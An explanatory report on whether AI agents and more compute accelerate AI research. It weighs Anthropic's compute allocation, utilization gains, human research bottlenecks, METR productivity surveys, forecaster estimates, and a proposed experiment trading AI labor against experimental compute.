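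So far, research has not lost out to customers at Anthropic. Between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, spending on serving customers grew about 2.3-fold, while estimated spending on training, research and internal use grew fivefold. Capacity used to serve customers can also help research later, because it brings in revenue that can pay for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in one of their models. New chips take time to arrive, however, and Anthropic says it buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead.

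Higher allocation lets a cluster run more jobs at once but doesn't make any of them faster, so large experiments remain slow. In the 1.9-fold scenario, improvements in goodput and MFU together shorten a run by a factor of about 1.7, so a 60-day experiment still takes 36 days. A series of five such experiments, each depending on the previous result, takes six months instead of ten.

Researchers can't always use small experiments instead. One interviewee pointed out that training with human feedback works on GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study in which better pretraining methods cut compute needs 2.5-fold a year for frontier models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If that pattern continues, many future improvements will show their value only in large runs. The pattern may partly exist because companies kept building larger models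 and so had good reason to look for methods that suited larger models.

People may become the tighter limit before compute does. If researchers still have to do a fifth of the work themselves, such as choosing directions and reviewing results, even instant agents can make total labor only five times as productive. The formula then gives a research pace of 2.1 times today's with current compute, and 3.0 times with 1.9 times as much useful compute. The ceiling of 32 no longer matters in this case, although extra compute still helps.

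*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this limit in more detail. In the model, only humans can do some research tasks. The share of these tasks shrinks as AI becomes more capable, but not when AI only becomes more efficient and does the same tasks with less compute. The model leaves out limits on training and experimental compute, so it can't show whether better utilization would matter.

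### Evidence on the overall pace of research

Researchers can report large productivity gains even if research speeds up only modestly. In a 2026 METR survey, workers estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, which implies a research pace of about 1.2 to 1.4 times the old one if labor and compute have equal weights. Even if the fourfold gain that Anthropic's engineers reported were accurate and applied to all research labor, the formula would give a pace of 1.9 times the old one with equal weights, and 1.5 times if compute has a weight of 0.7.

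The laboratory tests that Cunningham and colleagues review are uneven in the same way. AI systems generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimization problem, but they have low success rates on complex debugging. They could therefore score well on optimization problems while making research only slightly faster overall.

Outsiders would also find it hard to detect acceleration. Estimates of how fast AI becomes more efficient range from 1.5-fold a year for pretraining small models to tenfold a year for all methods together. These estimates depend on companies' training compute, which has been uncertain since 2024. Research staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year while the world's stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold a year, so there has been no period when labor grew quickly and compute stayed fixed.

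For their own calculation, Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, which implies that doubling effort about doubles efficiency in the long run. The 36% gain from better utilization would therefore eventually leave efficiency about 36% higher than it would otherwise have been, with growth gradually returning to its old rate. At threefold growth a year, that is a little over three months of progress, in addition to the direct benefit of having more compute for training. Feedback from better models would add to this, but it is probably too weak to sustain an acceleration.

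Whitfill and Cunningham, who co-wrote that paper, nevertheless do not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. In a note for METR (2026), they write that the evidence for any single bottleneck, including experimental compute, is not overwhelming. Forecasters have been more skeptical. In August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance that the growth of effective compute would triple by 2029, and forecasters with strong track records gave 8%. Those answers predate most of the rise in agent use at OpenAI.

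An experiment inside a laboratory could narrow the dispute. Cunningham and colleagues propose giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and experimental compute, with AI labor as a cheaper substitute for people. Doubling a team's labor would reveal little, because the result would be nearly the same for every plausible r. But agents could give a team 100 times as much labor on the same chips. With equal weights on labor and compute, the team would then work 3.9 times as fast if r is −0.4 and 7.7 times as fast if r is −0.1, a difference that a laboratory should be able to measure.
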